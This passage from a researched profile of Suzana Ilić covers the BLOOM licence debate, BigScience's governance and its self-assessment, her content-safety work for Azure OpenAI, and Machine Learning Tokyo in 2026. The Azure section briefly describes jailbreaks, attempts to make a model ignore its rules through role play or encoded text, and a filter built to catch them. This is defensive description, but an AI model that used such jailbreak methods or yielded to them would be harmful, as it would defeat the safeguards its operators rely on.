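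The licence's designers replied, in a text reproduced in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, that an open licence does nothing by itself to make people use a model responsibly. They accepted that openness and responsible use could conflict and said they had tried to balance the two. People kept asking whether they could redistribute BLOOM, so in August 2022 the designers published a version for any AI model and added "Open" to its name. *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* confirms that users could share BLOOM and models derived from it.

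This is a reasonable defence of the restrictions, but it does not make the licence open source. Le Scao and colleagues call BLOOM "open-access", which is more accurate.

Individual restrictions also drew objections. In the public thread *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, one reader had "a serious concern" about clause (e), which forbids publishing text from the model without disclosing that a machine generated it. The clause makes sense for a chatbot presented as a person, but it is harder to apply to someone who has BLOOM draft a paragraph and then rewrites most of it.

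It is also unclear who could enforce the rules. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), a blog post about the general version of the licence, describes a hypothetical case in which a company improves a BigScience model and someone uses the new version to harass a person online. The question is whether the victim or BigScience could sue the harasser, or whether the company would have to. This was especially awkward for BigScience, which had never become a legal entity. A licence can still discourage careful companies from harmful uses, but someone who wants to harass people is unlikely to worry about breaching it.

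### The London talk

While BLOOM was in training, Ilić gave a talk on BigScience to the NLP group at University College London. The Meetup announcement is undated, but it invited readers to follow the training live, which places the talk between March and early July 2022. No public recording seems to exist. According to the abstract, Ilić planned to show how decentralized, community-driven research and jointly designed release strategies could make AI development more accessible, transparent and responsible, with Hugging Face providing the open-source infrastructure. The announcement also called BLOOM "open source", a description its licence does not support.

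The argument about responsibility has some merit. BigScience included lawyers, linguists and ethicists from early on, so it could write the licence before release and ask a newspaper such as *Le Monde* for permission to use its articles. A company could do both too, but outsiders would have less chance to check or object. But BigScience admitted mainly researchers. The people Jernite and colleagues most wanted to protect, those who would live with the effects of LLMs, were represented mostly by experts who took an interest in them.

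BigScience's research was more decentralized than its management. Participants could propose a working group, add a language, or object to a line in the charter. But the chat channels belonged to Hugging Face, its co-founder was general chair, and its staff often stepped in when consensus was too slow for a deadline. Ilić helped provide this central coordination. BigScience would have struggled to finish without it, because the project had one supercomputer and a fixed date for the training data.

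## Published lessons and later positions, 2022 to 2026

In December 2022, five months after BLOOM's release, Akiki and colleagues published a case study of how BigScience had worked. Ilić was the sixth of seven authors, all of whom had taken part in the project. Three of them, including BigScience's general chair, Thomas Wolf, worked at Hugging Face. The study is therefore a self-assessment, though a fairly candid one. Its arguments belong to the whole group, and there is no way to tell which came from Ilić.

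### The case against training first

The paper criticizes an approach it calls "train first, ask questions later", in which a developer builds a large model and considers ethics and governance only after something has gone wrong. Its first objection is that web text is not a neutral picture of the world, though many people treat it as one, because only people with internet access can add to it. A model trained on that text learns a lot about groups that write a lot online and little about everyone else, and it may then reinforce the imbalance. A developer who notices this after training has few good options, because filtering the output can remove insults but can't teach the model a language that was rare in its training data.

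Companies have an incentive to use web text anyway, because it is plentiful and easy to get. The case study uses the philosopher Ulrich Krohs's term "convenience experimentation" for choosing data and methods for those reasons, without asking whether they suit the problem. BigScience partly did the same, taking more than a third of ROOTS from the web collection OSCAR.

The paper also describes a risk in its own remedy. A rich institution might gather texts in a neglected language, keep control of them and leave, which critics call "helicopter research". BigScience tried to avoid this by giving participants a say in the goals and something they could use afterwards. At its data hackathons, for instance, people could list any language resource that mattered to their own work, even if it was no use for training BLOOM.

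The case study also claims that nonprofit collectives are "an important counterweight" to a field that often treats ethics as damage control. It names seven: EleutherAI, ML Collective, Cohere For AI, MLT, Masakhane, MD4SG and BigScience itself. This is not a neutral assessment, since the list includes the authors' own project, Ilić's nonprofit and the research lab of Cohere, where Matthias Gallé then worked.

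The claim holds in a limited sense. MLT taught people for free, and EleutherAI and BigScience released models that outsiders could examine. But a counterweight should also change what the large companies do, and the paper gives no evidence that any of these groups had done that.

### Who took part and what they thought

The strongest evidence in the case study is its count of 365 traceable contributors among more than 1,200 people who registered. The count probably leaves out some people who helped, such as a lawyer who persuaded everyone in a meeting but never edited a file.

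The geographical figures are rougher. The paper gives 38 countries of residence, but its list has only 29 names and leaves out the United States, home of the largest group. Three of the 29 are in sub-Saharan Africa (Kenya, Nigeria and Ghana), which is not many for a model meant to cover 21 Niger-Congo languages. However, a Yoruba speaker living in Paris would count under France, so the list may understate how many contributors knew these languages.

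When the project ended, the organizers also surveyed participants, and 24 people answered. Most had a background in computer science, often combined with another subject such as linguistics, statistics or law. Most also said they had worked mainly with other computer scientists, even though the project had emphasized mixing disciplines. The majority were unpaid and took part because they wanted to learn something or believed in the goals.

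Respondents liked the project's openness and described the community as inclusive and multicultural. They rated communication within their own working groups very highly but communication between groups much lower. People who joined late had trouble navigating the many channels and groups. Some disliked the dominance of English. Asked what they would change, most wanted more steering, an earlier start or more money.

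Almost 70% of the 24 respondents, or about 16 people, said they would join a follow-up project, and nobody ruled it out. If the respondents were a random sample of a large group, the usual margin of error would be about 19 percentage points, so the true share could be between 48% and 86%.

But the 24 respondents chose to answer, so they were not a random sample, and someone who had given up after a month was unlikely to reply. If all 24 were among the 365 traced contributors, the true share who wanted to return could be anywhere from 4% (16 of 365), if none of the other 341 did, to 98%, if all of them did.

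The survey's complaints are more useful than its percentages. Even a few people getting lost among the channels shows that this could happen, and respondents who liked the project had little reason to invent faults. The survey doesn't show how common these problems were, or why hundreds of people registered but ended up with no visible contribution to the released work.

### No legal entity, no pay

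BigScience was inspired by the moon landings, the sequencing of the human genome and the detection of gravitational waves, which all had budgets and salaried staff. Without a legal entity, BigScience could not raise money, hire anyone or cover costs other than computing. It could not, for example, pay a licence fee to the owner of a text collection.

Staying informal avoided setting up an organization, which would have taken too long, and let engineers at technology companies join as individuals without asking several layers of management to approve a consortium. But the lack of a formal body made joining harder at companies where the legal department had a strong say in what employees did.

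Akiki and colleagues acknowledge that everything depended on volunteers' motivation and on the time their other deadlines left them. They don't make the connection, but relying on volunteers probably conflicted with their aim of including under-represented people, because a researcher with a salary and a tolerant employer can give a project several hours a week much more easily than a freelance translator can.

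### Breadth against the deadline

The authors concede that they could have trained a multilingual model with far fewer people. They would have needed only some of the modelling groups, the engineering group and enough work to filter OSCAR. They rejected this because it would have meant abandoning inclusion and responsibility, which were the reason for the project.

The broader plan was difficult to schedule. Ideally, a project decides how it will govern its data, then looks for sources, prepares the text and analyses it, and may revise its original rules after the analysis. BigScience could not wait for each step to finish, so its groups worked on many of them at once, with mixed success. For example, if one group spends two months collecting newspaper archives while another is still deciding what permission the project needs, the first group may have to discard its work or go back to every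 publisher.

The commitment to listen to participants made planning harder still, because new people brought expertise and objections that meant changing the plan. The authors could not have known at the start how many people would join or what they would be good at. They hoped that later projects would work out earlier which results depended on which others.

The BigScience case study says it is "far from certain" that the project would have achieved what it did without the resources Hugging Face added as deadlines approached. This is the case study's most important admission, and it weakens the claim about counterweights. BigScience was an alternative to corporate research, but it relied on a company's paid staff and a state's supercomputer. Another group of volunteers could copy its charter and meeting schedule and still fail without similar support.

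The paper's main practical advice is to put significant resources into technical program managers early. If the part-time post counts as half, BigScience had 20 working groups for each full-time manager. Ilić was a technical program manager at Hugging Face in 2022, so she had some stake in the advice, but it fits the survey, in which respondents wanted more steering and better communication between groups. Both are part of a program manager's job.

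BigScience produced more than a model and a dataset. By one published count, it led to at least 16 other papers. In one week-long event, 30 legal scholars studied the laws that apply to language models in different countries. Participants also started two follow-up projects, BigCode and BigLAM, and a consortium, funded by the European Commission, on models that combine speech and text. Unlike BigScience, the consortium had public funding for something other than computing.

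### Content safety at Microsoft

Ilić next worked at Microsoft, where the staff directory The Org, in its entry *Suzana Ilic*, lists her as a principal product manager from October 2022. If the date is right, she had already changed jobs when the case study appeared with MLT as her affiliation. The directory is not a Microsoft source, and it overstates her role in BigScience, listing her as a co-lead of the project when she co-chaired one of its working groups. It also lists a PhD in NLP, which she was still working towards in 2019. The entry mentions GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, so at least part of it was written after that.

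According to the directory, Ilić worked on responsible AI and led the content safety product for Azure OpenAI, the Microsoft cloud service through which businesses use OpenAI's models. *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service* (Zarfati, 2023) describes how the service's filters worked in November 2023. It does not mention Ilić, so it does not show what she contributed to the product.

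The filters checked both the user's prompt and the model's answer for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. They rated the text safe, low, medium or high in each category, and by default they blocked anything rated medium or above. Customers had previously only been able to make the filters stricter. Now a publisher editing crime novels, for example, could raise the threshold for violence to high, so that a stabbing scene rated medium would be allowed, and leave the other three categories unchanged. Customers still needed Microsoft's approval to switch the filters off.

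A separate filter checked prompts for jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model ignore its rules, for instance through role play or encoded text. It could catch an attempt before the model produced anything harmful. Customers could also add blocklists of specific words or patterns. These have much the same weakness as the word lists that had frustrated Ilić as a student, because a list that blocks a slur also blocks messages from people reporting that they were called one.

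Filtering also made answers appear more slowly, because the service normally held back each piece of text until the filter had checked it. Zarfati announced an option to show the text immediately and check it afterwards, but acknowledged that users might see harmful passages before the filter reacted. Microsoft planned to offer the option only to approved customers.

Microsoft ran the models on its own servers and could check requests for misuse as they came in, whereas BigScience had to trust people who had downloaded BLOOM to obey its licence. But keeping the models on Microsoft's servers also means that outsiders cannot study them as they can study BLOOM.

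Filtering also comes late by the case study's standards, because it doesn't change what went into the training data. But Ilić had not necessarily changed her mind, since a company that sells access to a finished model still has to decide how to handle harmful requests, regardless of how well someone chose the data.

### Later posts and stated interests

In June 2026 Ilić's profile on X listed her as affiliated with Microsoft CoreAI and as a visiting scholar at New York University's Global AI Frontier Lab. Microsoft's *Accelerating the AI Platform Shift* (2025) describes CoreAI as a newly formed engineering organization that builds infrastructure and tools for AI applications, so her affiliation with it dates from about 2025 at the earliest. Ilić may have changed jobs within the company, or Microsoft may have moved her team. NYU's *Past Events* lists an April 2025 talk by the computer scientist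 Kyunghyun Cho in the lab's seminar series, so the lab was active by then. The evidence for Ilić's visiting post is her own profile.

As of June 2026, her Hugging Face profile listed her interests as "LLMs, Open Source, Open Science". Open science had been part of her work at MLT and BigScience, and she still listed it while working for a company that sells access to closed models. She also belonged to a group on the site called MCP-1st-Birthday, presumably named for the first anniversary, in November 2025, of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. If so, she was still joining community projects around then.

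Her later publications came from the BigScience project. They include the ROOTS paper, which is the newest on the profile and is dated March 2023 there, and the 2024 paper on the data catalogue.

The case study is also a limited guide to what Ilić thinks about AI risk. It covers biased data, excluded groups and private development without outside oversight. It does not discuss whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or escape human control, and its recommendations are for researchers running projects, not for lawmakers. The 2022 article by Jernite, Ilić and colleagues comes closer to discussing regulation, warning that secrecy leaves regulators reacting to harm after the fact, but like the case study it is a joint statement. Her job at Microsoft is little evidence of her personal views on AI risk or regulation.

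### Machine Learning Tokyo in 2026

MLT still existed in June 2026, with Ilić as an organizer. On its Meetup page, it claimed a community of 12,000, up from the 8,000 it had once advertised, and the page listed 10,765 members. These figures, like the earlier ones, measure sign-ups rather than attendance.

The group also reported holding more than 300 workshops, study sessions, talks and hackathons since its founding, up from just over 50 by May 2019. That averages about three a month over the seven years in between, although most of them could have taken place early in that period. Events remained free.

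The page had become more commercial. It named two sponsors, the synthetic voice company ElevenLabs and Corehire AI, which promises employers a shortlist of candidates within minutes. Corehire AI also appeared under the heading "From idea to product", so it may have grown out of the community. MLT invited members to join a career network, and anyone who signed up for an event agreed to receive its newsletter unless they opted out. These seem reasonable ways for a volunteer group to cover its costs, but they give MLT a reason to keep its membership count high.

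The page also carried affiliate links to AI tools, including v0 for "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and having a model write it. In MLT's early workshops, by contrast, participants typed every line themselves. Tools like v0 let people build software without knowing how to program, though they may learn less about how it works.
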